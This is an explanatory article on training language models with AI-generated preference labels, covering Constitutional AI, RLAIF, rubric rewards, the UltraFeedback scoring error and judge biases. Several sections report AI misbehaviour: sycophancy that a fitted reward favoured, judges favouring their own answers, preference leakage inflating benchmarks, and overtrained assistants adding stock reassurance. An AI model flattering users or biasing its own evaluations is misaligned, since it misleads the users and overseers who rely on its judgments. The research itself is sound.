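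1. The model writes two answers to a prompt designed to elicit harm.
2. A program draws one of 16 principles at random. One of them asks which answer is less harmful and tells the judge to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say.
3. The judge, a language model without preference training, reads some worked examples, the conversation, the principle and the two answers, marked (A) and (B). The prompt ends with "The answer is:".
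4. The program reads off the probability that the judge gives to each option and rescales the two to sum to 1.

Suppose the judge gives (A) a probability of 0.42 and (B) 0.14, with the rest going to other words. Rescaling turns these into 0.75 and 0.25. They become a soft label, which records a probability instead of a winner. If q is the probability for answer A, the loss is

loss = −q ln σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − q) ln σ(r_B − r_A)

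The loss is smallest when the reward gap equals the log-odds of q, which is 1.10 for q = 0.75. A hard label sets q to 1, which gives the gap no finite target. Bai and colleagues found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones. They attribute this to the judge's probabilities being fairly well calibrated, so that options given 75% were right about 75% of the time. They tested calibration on 438 comparisons written by Anthropic's own researchers, so "right" means agreeing with those researchers.

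Each pair is judged under a randomly chosen principle, so the reward model learns roughly the average verdict across principles. If the judge would favour an answer with 90% probability under half the principles and 50% under the rest, the reward model learns to favour it with about 70% probability. Many of the 16 principles were similar, so a concern that appeared in several of them got more weight. Bai and colleagues describe their choice of principles as fairly ad hoc, and the resulting weights were presumably no more deliberate.

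They also tried having the judge reason step by step before choosing. The reasoning usually committed it to one option, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1 and led the trained assistant to give more extreme responses. To fix this, they clamped every label to between 40% and 60%. A verdict of 98% then implies a reward gap of 0.41 instead of 3.89. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by about 58 for the smaller gap, and by a 17-digit number for the larger one. Clamping therefore limits how far training shifts the policy, but it compresses strong preferences, as random label error does.

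Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained on human harmlessness labels, and it was almost never evasive. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the human labels. Anthropic had collected them by asking which answer was more or less harmful, which favoured evasion, but told the crowdworkers in the new test to prefer thoughtful answers to evasive ones. The model trained on human labels was therefore marked down for behaviour those labels had favoured. Still, AI labels make it easier to change what is rewarded, because a developer can rewrite a principle and relabel everything without hiring crowdworkers again.

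Training the assistant for too long made it respond too harshly to harmful prompts or add stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When asked whether white people are superior to other races, it firmly rejected the idea and then told the user that they were worthy exactly as they were. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers, which seemed to help.

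### RLAIF and human labels compared

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google isolated the effect of replacing human labels with AI ones, which Bai and colleagues had not done. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The researchers took existing datasets of human comparisons, had a large PaLM 2 model relabel the pairs, and trained one small model with each set of labels. They showed this judge every pair in both orders and averaged its probabilities. They gave it no constitution, only a request to pick the better answer or, in some versions, instructions like those written for human annotators.

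People then compared the trained models with a baseline that had learned only from example answers.

| Human verdict | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summary preferred to the baseline's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful reply preferred to the baseline's | 63% | 64% |
| Reply rated harmless (baseline: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

In direct comparisons, people preferred the AI-labelled model's summaries 50% of the time and its helpful replies 52% of the time. Neither result is distinguishable from a tie. Because people were the judges, this is better evidence for AI labels than tests judged by another AI model. Lee and colleagues also tried combining human and AI labels and found no improvement over human labels alone, though they think other ways of combining them might work.

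The judge's agreement with people did not predict these results well. It matched at most 78% of the human labels on summaries, 69% on helpfulness and 72% on harmlessness, yet on harmlessness its labels produced a safer model than the human labels did. Lee and colleagues consider 78% good because human annotators agree on 73–77% of such summary comparisons. But the 78% comes only from pairs on which the human labeller was highly confident, which should be easier to judge, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

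A much smaller judge, the same size as the model being trained, matched only 62.7% of the human labels for summaries. People still preferred the resulting model to the baseline 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% with the large judge. Much of the small judge's disagreement with people may therefore have been random error, which the reward model could average out. In another test, the small judge replaced the reward model and rated each summary from 1 to 10 during training. The reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from the model trained on the small judge's pairwise labels.

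Giving the judge detailed instructions, rather than simply asking which answer was better, made little difference to how often it agreed with people. Agreement went from 76.1% to 77.4% on summaries, from 67.8% to 67.6% on helpfulness and from 69.4% to 70.1% on harmlessness. These small changes suggest that the judge already applied much the same criteria without the instructions, although the overall rates could hide individual judgments that changed in both directions.

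Lee and colleagues warn that an AI judge can pass its biases on to the labels and that training may amplify those biases. For medicine, law and employment, they recommend treating labels from trained human experts as the gold standard.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of separate principles with a long document that explains its reasons, because it believes a model needs to understand them to handle unfamiliar situations. According to *Claude’s new constitution*, Anthropic uses the document at various stages of training, and Claude uses it to generate synthetic data, including conversations, answers in line with the constitution and "rankings of possible responses". A ranking is a set of preference labels, so this effectively confirms that Claude labels answers under the constitution.

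Anthropic does not disclose how many rankings Claude produces, whether those rankings train a reward model, how Claude resolves conflicts between parts of the constitution, or what share of preference labels still comes from people. It warns that Claude's behaviour may depart from the constitution. A constitution can also shape a model without preference labels. Anthropic's alignment researchers describe experiments in which a model trains on AI-written documents, such as stories and texts about who Claude is, much as it learned from ordinary text.

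OpenAI discloses less about the role of its equivalent, the Model Spec, in training. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation", written mainly for people. OpenAI trains models to follow the Spec and tests them against it, but deliberately leaves out the training method, so it is unclear whether an AI judge uses the Spec to label answers. The company acknowledges that training can teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, and treats such behaviour as a serious bug (the sycophantic GPT-4o update would fit that description).

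OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), OpenAI says that its current models do not fully reflect the new version and that it is exploring training methods to help them internalise the principles.

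A March 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment blog contrasts reward models with AI judges that apply written rubrics. Reward models are trained on large amounts of human data and can learn sycophancy and other unintended preferences. Rubrics are easy to read and adjust, but developers check them against only a small set of human preferences. OpenAI's researchers therefore searched for rubrics that reproduce a reward model's choices, to find out what the model had learned.

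### Turning a constitution into 329 scores

Outside researchers have tested using Claude's constitution for labelling on open models. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) wanted a reward that people could read and edit. Other work already uses rubrics as rewards. *Rubrics as Rewards*, by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, for example, uses checklists with hand-set weights for tasks without a single right answer. Gaebler and colleagues instead estimated the weights from an AI judge's rankings.

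They first had Claude Opus 4.7 break the constitution into 329 rubric items. Each item quotes the relevant passage, defines one behaviour and describes each level of its scale. One item covers clever arguments for crossing an absolute limit. An answer scores 0 if it holds firm, 1 if it wavers slightly and 2 if it treats the argument as potentially decisive. Other AI models then graded sample answers repeatedly and revised items that gave inconsistent scores. Items that mixed two behaviours were split. "Political balance", for example, became separate scores for how well an answer develops left-leaning and right-leaning arguments.

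Most items rarely distinguished between answers in the experiments. The researchers kept items whose scores varied at least as much as those of a yes-or-no item that applies 10% of the time, plus those they planned to adjust. This left 89 active items.

The experiments used three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each served as its own judge, scoring the rubric items and ranking the answers before being trained on the result. To rank the answers, the model read the full constitution and a pool of answers, then repeatedly picked the best remaining one. This gave around 800 rankings of 4,000 answers per model, on political questions, harmful requests, feedback on a user's work and job recommendations.

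The reward is a weighted sum of the item scores:

r(x, y) = β₁φ₁(x, y) + … + β₈₉φ₈₉(x, y)

Here φᵢ is the score of answer y to prompt x on item i, and βᵢ is its weight. The researchers chose the weights that made the observed rankings most likely under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two answers:

P(answer k is picked next) = exp(r_k) / Σ exp(r_j)

The sum runs over all the answers not yet picked. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the best answer comes first with probability 0.67 and the second-best comes next with probability 0.73, so the whole ranking has probability 0.49.

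To train a model, the researchers scored a fresh pool of answers for each prompt and had the model imitate the one with the highest reward. They could then change a weight and select again from the same pools to see the effect. Increasing the weight on four helpfulness items made the trained models both more helpful and more harmful, so a developer can set the balance explicitly. In Constitutional AI, that balance depended on the mixture of labels. Shifting weight from liberal to conservative argumentation moved the models' answers to the right, even on topics absent from the training data, such as abortion and guns. Broad knowledge scores stayed fairly stable.

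### Why a flattering answer could still win

Claude's constitution discourages sycophancy, and Gemma was given the whole text when it ranked the answers. Yet the fitted weight for sycophancy was positive for Gemma, close to zero for Qwen, and negative for GPT-OSS.

To score sycophancy, the grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a fresh answer from the same model and compares it with the original. The score does not simply count compliments, because a good poem may deserve them. If the model gives a poem 3 out of 5 when the prompt omits the user's opinion, but 5 when the user says they love it, its judgment has moved towards what the user wants to hear. If the rating instead fell from 3 to 2, that would count under a separate item, performative independence, because the judgment would have moved away from the user's view.

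Suppose, for illustration, that the weight on sycophancy is 0.2 and two answers differ only in their sycophancy scores, which are 3 and 0. The more sycophantic answer's reward is 0.6 higher than the other's, so it would win 65% of comparisons. If 0.5 were subtracted from the weight, its reward would be 0.9 lower than the other's, and it would win 29%.

Gaebler and colleagues corrected the reward in this way, by subtracting a penalty for both sycophancy and performative independence. They then asked the trained models to rate the same work for users who said they liked it and users who said they disliked it. The penalty substantially narrowed the gap between the two ratings for all three models. This held for written arguments too, although training had covered only poems and mathematical solutions. With strong penalties, the gap was smaller than in any of the existing models they tested.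 Some of the gap remained, partly because the grader sometimes gave the more sycophantic answer a lower sycophancy score.

As a separate safeguard, the researchers refitted the reward so that desirable behaviours could not get a negative weight or undesirable ones a positive weight. The rankings still determined the size of each weight. Repeating the penalty experiments from this starting point gave similar results. On its own, the constraint would probably reduce Gemma's sycophancy weight only to zero. The explicit penalty is still needed because a zero weight stops rewarding flattery but doesn't discourage it.

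It is less certain how much the positive weight reveals about Gemma as a judge. The fit estimates 89 weights at once, and the one for sycophancy may partly reflect another quality that Gemma's rankings favored but the other items didn't measure. Each model also graded its own answers, so the three may differ in how they scored answers as well as in how they ranked them. Either way, the same constitution produced three rewards that treated sycophancy differently, and no one could have predicted from the text alone how each would treat it.

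### Deliberately biased labels

A penalty works only for a fault that someone has noticed, so Gaebler and colleagues also tested whether a rubric can keep out a bias that nobody corrects. They described a person to the model and asked it which of two jobs to recommend. One job was in an occupation with at least 90% women, and the other was in an occupation with at most 10% women. Each description appeared once with a woman's name and once with a man's.

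They then corrupted the preference labels. Whenever the preferred recommendation went against the gender stereotype, they reversed the label with probability q. If a share s of the labels fitted the stereotype to begin with, the new share is

s + q(1 − s)

The initial share was between 52% and 58%, depending on the model. A q of 0.4 raises a share of 55% to 73%, and a q of 1 raises it to 100%.

The researchers trained five conventional neural reward models on these labels, refitted the rubric reward, and used each to select training answers. With the neural reward models, the trained models' recommendations became much more stereotyped as q rose, and the bias spread to film recommendations, which were not in the training data. With the rubric reward, the recommendations changed little at any q, with or without constraints on the signs of the weights.

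The rubric resists the bias because one item measures how much an answer changes when the grader removes the person's gender, but not which gender benefits. No weight on this item can therefore consistently reward stereotypes. For example, if the model recommends electrician when it doesn't know the person's gender, then recommending dental hygienist to a woman counts as different treatment, while recommending electrician to a man does not, even though both fit the stereotype.

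The design somewhat favoured the rubric, because its fit combined 200 corrupted hiring pairs with about 600 untouched rankings from the other tasks, while the neural models' additional training used only 400 corrupted hiring pairs. Training the neural models on the same mixture would show how much of the protection comes from the rubric itself. Given the explanation above, a good part probably does, but the limits that keep a rubric from learning unwanted preferences also keep it from learning legitimate ones that its writers forgot. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that behaviours missing from the rubric remain outside direct control. They also trained only on the best answer from a fixed pool, which gives a model far less opportunity to exploit scoring errors than reinforcement learning does.

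### Who fills the gaps

Supporters of constitutions argue that writing principles down keeps people in charge. Bai and colleagues say they aimed to make human supervision more efficient and transparent, not to remove it. OpenAI argues that if a model's only rule were to be helpful and safe, people could not debate which content it should refuse, and the model would decide. It adds that greater intelligence does not settle such trade-offs, because they depend on values.

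This is a good argument for having a written constitution, but it doesn't establish that the constitution determines the labels. A judge told to prefer the answer of a wise and friendly person still has to work out what such a person would say. In *Constitutional AI*, the number of principles used for rewriting answers had no significant effect on how harmless the rewrites were, which suggests that much of their harmlessness came from the model's existing idea of harm. The small effect of detailed instructions on Google's judge and the positive sycophancy weight for Gemma suggest the same.

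Longer documents and worked examples can narrow the gaps if they cover difficult cases, where a judge might go either way and has to rely most on its own tendencies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that in many of the new examples several considerations all support the same answer, so the examples teach little about difficult cases.

Human labellers also fill gaps in their guidelines, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did by rewarding evasive answers. But a large group of people will usually fill the gaps in different ways, while a single AI judge tends to apply the same quirk to every pair of responses, and the reward model learns that quirk as if it were one of the principles.

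On this evidence, people keep control by checking what the labels reward against the constitution. Gemma's reward favoured sycophancy until the researchers looked at the weight on it and changed it. They could do this only because the rubric had an item for sycophancy and the reward had weights that people could read. A conventional reward model trained on the same rankings would have no such item or readable weights, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published weights of this kind for its own models.

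Human control can still leave decisions to very few people. Gaebler and colleagues moved their models' politics across a range comparable to that of existing models by changing one setting. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) point out that it is unclear how to settle a constitution fairly with input from everyone it affects, and they propose generating one from users' own expectations and reasons. Bai and colleagues also wanted a wider group to redo their 16 principles. Anthropic consulted outside experts and earlier Claude models on its new text, and OpenAI invites public comments on the Spec. Wider consultation would make the text more legitimate, but the weights would still come from the judge's rankings or from whichever developer edits them.

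## UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled entirely by an AI judge

Constitutional AI still relied on people to label helpfulness. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, left every judgment to GPT-4. They built their dataset in four steps:

1. Take 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, covering open-ended chat, complex instructions and questions that invite false answers.
2. For each prompt, draw four of 17 models at random and have each write an answer. A randomly chosen principle, such as being honest or helpful, guides each answer.
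3. Show GPT-4 the prompt and all four answers at once. For each answer, GPT-4 explains its reasoning and gives a score from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.
4. Show GPT-4 each answer again by itself and ask for a written critique and one overall score, up to 10.

This produced 255,864 answers and more than a million scores. The 17 models ranged from GPT-4 down to small open ones, and the researchers included several sizes from the same series. The same writing style would then appear at different levels of quality, which would make a reward model less likely to learn style instead of quality. Since GPT-4 was also the judge, it scored one of its own answers for roughly a quarter of the prompts.

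Developers had to convert the scores into preference labels. For Zephyr, an open chat model from the company Hugging Face, they marked the answer with the highest overall score as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected. This conversion discards the separate scores for each quality. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that when helpfulness conflicts with safety, choosing a single label requires a value judgment. Safety was not among the four qualities GPT-4 scored. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes training on UltraFeedback as distillation from more capable models rather than learning from human feedback.

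### Why open projects use it

Little human preference data is public. When Cui and colleagues compared open datasets in 2023, UltraFeedback had 340,025 preference pairs, while the largest dataset labelled by people had 118,263, all from Anthropic's work on helpfulness. Another had 92,858 pairs, mostly useful for summarisation, and the other three had fewer than 20,000 each.

The shortage has continued. According to Lambert, as of 2026 nobody has released an open model together with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent human datasets come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer project. A small contract for human labels costs around $500,000, and teams often have to throw out much of the early data. The default contract terms often forbid the buyer to publish the labels.

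A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback also predicted human choices fairly well. It matched an average of 66.8% of the labels in four human datasets, while the best open competitor tested on all four matched 60.1%. Adding human-labelled data to the training mix raised the average to 71.0%, but three of the four tests came from datasets that were now in the mix. On the fourth, accuracy rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%.

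### The scoring error

Argilla, a data annotation company, found a serious error in UltraFeedback in November 2023 while preparing to train its model Notus. Its staff sorted the chosen answers by overall score and noticed that some of the highest-scoring ones were bad. They then compared the scores with GPT-4's critiques and found that some answers with a score of 10 had scathing critiques.

The Argilla developer dvsrepo (2023) reported in *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* that answers that should have had the lowest score, 1 or less, had scores such as 10, 8.0 or 7.5. The original scores may have been multiplied by ten, so that 1 became 10 and 0.8 became 8.0, and dvsrepo suggested dividing the affected scores by ten.

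Another developer then ran a sentiment classifier over the critiques to find the faulty scores. About 1,800 answers had a score of 10 and a clearly negative critique. Among the 9,964 answers with a score of at least 9, higher scores went with more negative critiques (a correlation of −0.60). The count is rough because the classifier also made mistakes, such as labelling a critique that began "Your response didn't follow the instruction" as positive with 99% confidence.

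The prompt for that critique asked the model to act as a customer service chatbot for the bank Wells Fargo. According to GPT-4, the answer contained no output, yet it had a score of 10. The table uses invented numbers for the scores of three other answers and for the empty answer's true ratings to show the consequences.

| Answer | Recorded overall score | Corrected overall score | Average of the four ratings |
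|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | **10** | 1 | 1.5 |
| A | 7 | **7** | 4.0 |
| B | 6.5 | 6.5 | **4.25** |
| C | 5 | 5 | 3.0 |

With the recorded scores, Zephyr's rule labels the empty answer as chosen and one of the other three as rejected, so the label is wrong whichever of the three is used. With the corrected scores, the rule labels A as chosen, and the empty answer has a one-in-three chance of being the rejected one. Argilla switched to the average of the four ratings without waiting for corrected scores. In this example, the average picks B.

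According to Argilla's *Introducing Notus*, the new rule changed the chosen answer for about 30,000 of some 63,000 prompts. The error explains only a small part of this, because Argilla had narrowed it down to about 2,000 examples, or 3% of prompts. More than nine in ten of the changes must therefore resemble the switch from A to B, where two sets of GPT-4 scores disagree about which answer is best. No one had shown that the averages were closer to what people want, and Argilla left open whether they would work better than corrected overall scores.

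The new labels had little effect on the trained model. Notus, which otherwise used the same training recipe as Zephyr, won 91.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, against Zephyr's 90.6%, and scored 7.30 on MT-Bench, against 7.34. The AlpacaEval difference comes to about seven of the benchmark's 805 prompts. The model's documentation, Argilla's *notus-7b-v1*, also says that UltraFeedback contains prompts from TruthfulQA, so neither model's score on that benchmark is reliable.

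The changes would have little effect if most of them swapped one good answer for another, and correct labels would outnumber the 3% that were wrong. But the error was systematic and always favoured the worst answers. Average benchmark scores would not show whether Zephyr had become slightly more likely to give an empty or useless reply.

The error may also have affected Cui and colleagues' own results. On the human dataset they didn't train on, a reward model trained with the overall scores was right 62.0% of the time, compared with 65.2% for one trained with the four ratings. They suggest this is because separate ratings are more precise and because GPT-4's standards stay consistent when it rates all four answers together. If they used the faulty scores, the error could also explain the gap.

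### Choosing which pairs to label

Zephyr and Notus both paired the best of four answers with a random one of the other three. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested whether choosing the pairs more carefully would reduce the labels needed. In its March 2026 rebuild of the dataset, 30 open models from 12 families answer each prompt. A reward model made of several small networks predicts a score r for each answer, and the spread σ of the networks' predictions indicates how uncertain the score is. A selection rule then picks two answers, an AI judge labels the pair, and the reward model trains on the new labels before the next batch.

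One of the two new selection rules, DeltaUCB, picks the pair with the largest gap under optimistic assumptions:

gap = (r₁ + βσ₁) − (r₂ − βσ₂)

Here β sets how much uncertainty counts. Suppose three answers have predicted scores of 2.0, 1.8 and −1.0, and βσ is 0.3 for each. The first and second have an optimistic gap of 0.8, and the first and third have one of 3.6, so DeltaUCB sends the first and third to the judge. Several older rules are designed to find the best answer and tend to compare the first with the second. The other new rule, DRTS, also selects for a large gap but adds some randomness.

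The researchers used DPO to train the same 8B model on each set of pairs, and separately trained a reward model. The table shows gains in percentage points over the starting model.

| How the pair is chosen | Answers judged per prompt | Average gain on four benchmarks | Gain on a reward-model test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original UltraFeedback pairs | 4 | 3.7 | 29.5 |
| Two random answers | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
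| Two answers likely to be the best (DTS) | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| The most uncertain pair (InfoMax) | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Large predicted gap (DRTS) | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Large predicted gap (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B, without a judge | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

With the new rules, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better benchmark results than 60,000 random pairs. Comparing two strong answers works well for finding the best one, but a model learns little from the comparison because the label is more likely to be wrong and the answers differ less. These results support the delta learning hypothesis that the gap in quality between the answers matters more than how good either one is.

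The last row shows that a large gap is not enough to train a good reward model. Labels based only on model size gave the best DPO results but the worst reward model by far. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model to a lack of variety, since the same two models write every pair. Size labels also did much worse with two alternatives to DPO.

Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs, not 10,000, to match the results of training on the complete dataset. The method saves labels but not computation, because thirty models still have to answer every prompt. About half of DRTS's total gain came from AlpacaEval 2, which also relies on an AI judge. On the other three benchmarks, its average gain was 8.3 points, a clear improvement over the 3.6 points for random pairs. However, choosing pairs with a large gap mostly reduces random errors. If the judge favours some irrelevant feature,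 a model can learn that preference just as well from a smaller set of labels.

### Position and length

A judge has position bias if its verdict depends on where an answer appears in the prompt. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, measured this bias in records from an experiment by Laurito and colleagues. In that experiment, AI models chose between a description written by a person and one written by another model, and they saw every pair in both orders. They picked the first description between 11% and 92% of the time, depending on the judge and the texts. In the median run, the order decided 40% of the choices.

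Newer judges have the same problem. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models compare answers of about equal quality, also in both orders. Their figures imply that the two orders did not produce the same winner in about 16% of pairs for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 32% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 84% for Llama 3.1 8B. Order has the most influence when two answers are equally good, so these rates would be lower for pairs in which one answer is clearly better.

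Length bias means preferring a longer answer even when the extra text adds nothing. It is harder to measure because a longer answer is sometimes better. In the judge-labelled data that Curci and colleagues examined in 2026, the chosen answer was the longer one 55% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.20 in favour of length. For the two versions of UltraFeedback, the accuracy of always picking the longer answer corresponds to log-odds of 0.28 and 0.73.

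These figures don't measure how much of the preference is bias. A better test is to pad an answer without adding anything useful and check whether the judge prefers the padded version, similar to what Bharadwaj and colleagues did with rewritten answers.

### Whether judges prefer their own answers

A judge has self-preference bias if it favours an answer because its own model wrote it. A judge that often chooses its own model's answers does not necessarily have this bias, because a strong model may write better answers.

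Yang and colleagues tried to separate the two by comparing only answers of equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20 models tested, scored every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, and a choice counted only if the model picked its own answer in both orders. As a baseline, the model compared two answers from other models, one of which the researchers had designated as the target.

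self-preference = share of pairs where it picks its own answer − share where it picks the target

LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs and the target in 43.4%, a self-preference of 30.7 points. DeepSeek-V3.2's self-preference was 22.6 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite bias, picking its own answer in 19.3% of pairs and the target in 42.2%. Of the 20 models, eight significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly disfavoured them. More capable models were not reliably fairer.

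The method depends on the two scoring models correctly judging which answers are equal in quality. Their scores had a rank correlation of only 0.66 with each other, although human experts' groupings of difficult cases matched the equal-quality test 79.8% of the time. The results by type of task are less trustworthy, since one table in the paper gives Gemma 3 27B a self-preference of −0.12 for text generation and another gives +0.117.

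Subtracting the baseline corrects for order but not for general preferences about style or length, although Yang and colleagues say it removes them. Either answer in a baseline pair can serve as the target, so a preference for long answers helps the target as often as it hurts. If LongCat writes in a style that every judge scores highly, it will therefore seem to prefer itself.

To rule this out, a study has to check how other judges evaluate the same model's answers. Suppose models X and Y each choose between a human text and a text by X or Y.

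| Judge | Chooses X's text | Chooses Y's text |
|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 70% |
| Y | 78% | 72% |

X chooses its own text 80% of the time, but this is weak evidence of self-preference because Y chooses X's text almost as often. On average, the judges choose their own text 76% of the time and the other model's text 74% of the time, a difference of only 2 percentage points.

Żatuchin did this calculation for the five models in Laurito and colleagues' experiment, using 21,828 choices about consumer products, paper abstracts and films. The premium was 1.3 points for products, −1.0 for abstracts and 5.4 for films. The pooled premium was 1.9 points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), so the data do not show that the judges favoured their own model. The test would probably have detected an average premium of 3.4 points or more but could easily have missed a smaller one.

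All five models, however, strongly preferred text written by models. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77–95% of the time, while people did so only 36% of the time. The judges as a group also preferred some models' descriptions to others'. This second preference matters more for a dataset like UltraFeedback, in which models wrote all the answers.

The two studies measure different things, so their results need not conflict. Żatuchin estimated the average premium across five models. The average self-preference across Yang and colleagues' 20 models is also small, about 1.7 points, because the large positive and negative values mostly cancel out. The scales are not identical, so the similarity to Żatuchin's 1.9 is partly luck, but both results are compatible with individual judges that strongly favour or disfavour their own answers. It remains unclear how much of that is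 due to authorship and how much to style.

An older experiment by Tan and colleagues, which Żatuchin also reanalysed, found an advantage of 14.8 points for passages the judge had written itself. The judges answered questions using either a retrieved passage or one written by a model. A model's own passage repeats the answer the model would already give, so the judge may have favoured the passage because it agreed with that answer rather than because the judge had written it. Passages written by models from the same family had almost as large an advantage.

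### Preference leakage

Preference leakage occurs when the judge that evaluates a trained model is related to the model that supplied its training labels or answers. The two might be the same model or belong to the same family, or one might have been trained on the other's outputs. The trained model learns the labeller's preferences, and the judge then rewards those preferences as if they were signs of quality.

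Suppose people find two chatbots equally good. The first was trained on labels from a judge that favours headings, and now uses them in 80% of its answers. The second uses them in 20%. If an evaluator related to that judge gives headings a log-odds bonus of 1 and otherwise rates the answers equally, the first chatbot wins 64% of comparisons. A test for self-preference could miss this bias, because the evaluator doesn't need to recognise the chatbot's answers or favour its own.

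GPT-4 labelled the training data for Zephyr and Notus and also judged them on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. Their scores may reflect real improvements, but these benchmarks can't show how much of the improvement people would notice. Cui and colleagues tested on human-labelled datasets, and Google's comparison of AI and human labels included a human evaluation, so neither has this weakness.

There is little direct evidence here on how much family relationships between models matter. In Żatuchin's main reanalysis, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose each other's text 2.2 points less often than expected, but one pair of related models can't settle the question. In Tan and colleagues' data, the advantage for family members was 16.3 points, but that figure also comes from very few models, and the complication about shared beliefs applies to it.

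### How far the remedies work

The simplest remedy is to have the judge compare each pair in both orders, as Google's researchers did when comparing AI and human labels. This works well for position bias. In one run, Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions over human ones in 63% of all choices, but in 83% of those where it gave the same verdict in both orders. Averaging the two verdicts keeps every pair but pulls the results towards 50%, while dropping inconsistent pairs would have discarded 40% of them in Żatuchin's median run. Swapping also doubles the number of judgements and does not correct for bias towards length or style.

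A panel of judges from different companies reduces biases that vary from judge to judge. If one of five judges favours its own answers by 31 points and the others are neutral, the average vote shifts by about 6 points. A panel could also dilute quirks like Gemma's mild reward for sycophancy under Claude's constitution. But it can't remove a preference that all its members share. Averaged together, the five judges in Laurito and colleagues' experiment would still choose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time, more than twice as often as people did.

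Changing the question can also reduce self-preference bias. Yang and colleagues asked judges to pick a winner separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% among the most biased models, which would leave a judge like LongCat with a bias of about 21 points. Żatuchin cites earlier work in which rewriting both answers in one style cut self-preference by a third to a half, which is further evidence that much of the bias concerns style.

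Developers can also look at signals inside the judge as well as its final choice. The easiest to get are the probabilities it assigns to the two answers. If a judge gives 90% to whichever answer comes first, averaging over both orders produces a label of 50–50, which correctly records that it had no preference based on content. Another signal is perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. Earlier research that Żatuchin reviews found that judges give higher scores to text that is predictable to them, whoever wrote it, so a developer could check whether low perplexity explains a judge's verdicts.

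Some researchers look for self-preference in a judge's activations. Yang and colleagues argue that these methods often depend on strong assumptions about how a model works inside, or don't carry over to other model families. The methods also need access to activations, which companies rarely give for closed models such as GPT-4, the model that labelled UltraFeedback. Even with full access, a developer who finds that a judge favours familiar text or long answers still needs human comparisons to find out whether people favour them too.

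## Models that label their own answers

UltraFeedback's judge, GPT-4, stayed the same while other models trained on its labels. A developer can also have a model judge its own answers during training. Each round of training then changes both the answers and the judge, and the process needs no outside labels once the first round begins.

### One round of self-rewarding training

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tried this on Llama 2 70B. They began with human data from Open Assistant, a public dataset of answers that people wrote and ranked. The model learned to answer from 3,200 top-ranked examples and to grade from another 1,630. To make the grading examples, the researchers had a model write justifications and scores, and kept those that put the answers in the same order as the human rankings. The resulting model, M1, then went through the following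 round:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. M1 writes four answers to each prompt.
3. M1 grades each answer three times, and a program averages the scores. The grading prompt awards up to five points, for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.
4. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. If they tie, the program discards the pair.
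5. M1 trains on the pairs with DPO and becomes M2.

The first round produced 3,964 pairs. M2 then labelled 6,942 pairs of its own, which produced M3.

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Average answer length (characters) | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 9.94% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| M2 | 15.38% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| M3 | 20.44% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

The win rates come from GPT-4's judgments, and the answers more than doubled in length, so it is hard to tell how much they improved. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have affected the win rates. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, people also preferred the later models by wider margins, but the judges were the researchers themselves.

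The last column matters more for the loop, because the labels can keep improving only if the judge improves. Its figures rose from M1 to M3 even though M2 and M3 were trained on no new grading examples, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that follows instructions better also grades better. But the test covered only about 190 prompts, so each figure is uncertain by at least three points, as much as the whole rise.

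The model improved little at mathematics, coding and reasoning, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 60.3 to 57.7. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the training mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also notes the poor results in mathematics and has the model judge individual steps instead of whole answers.

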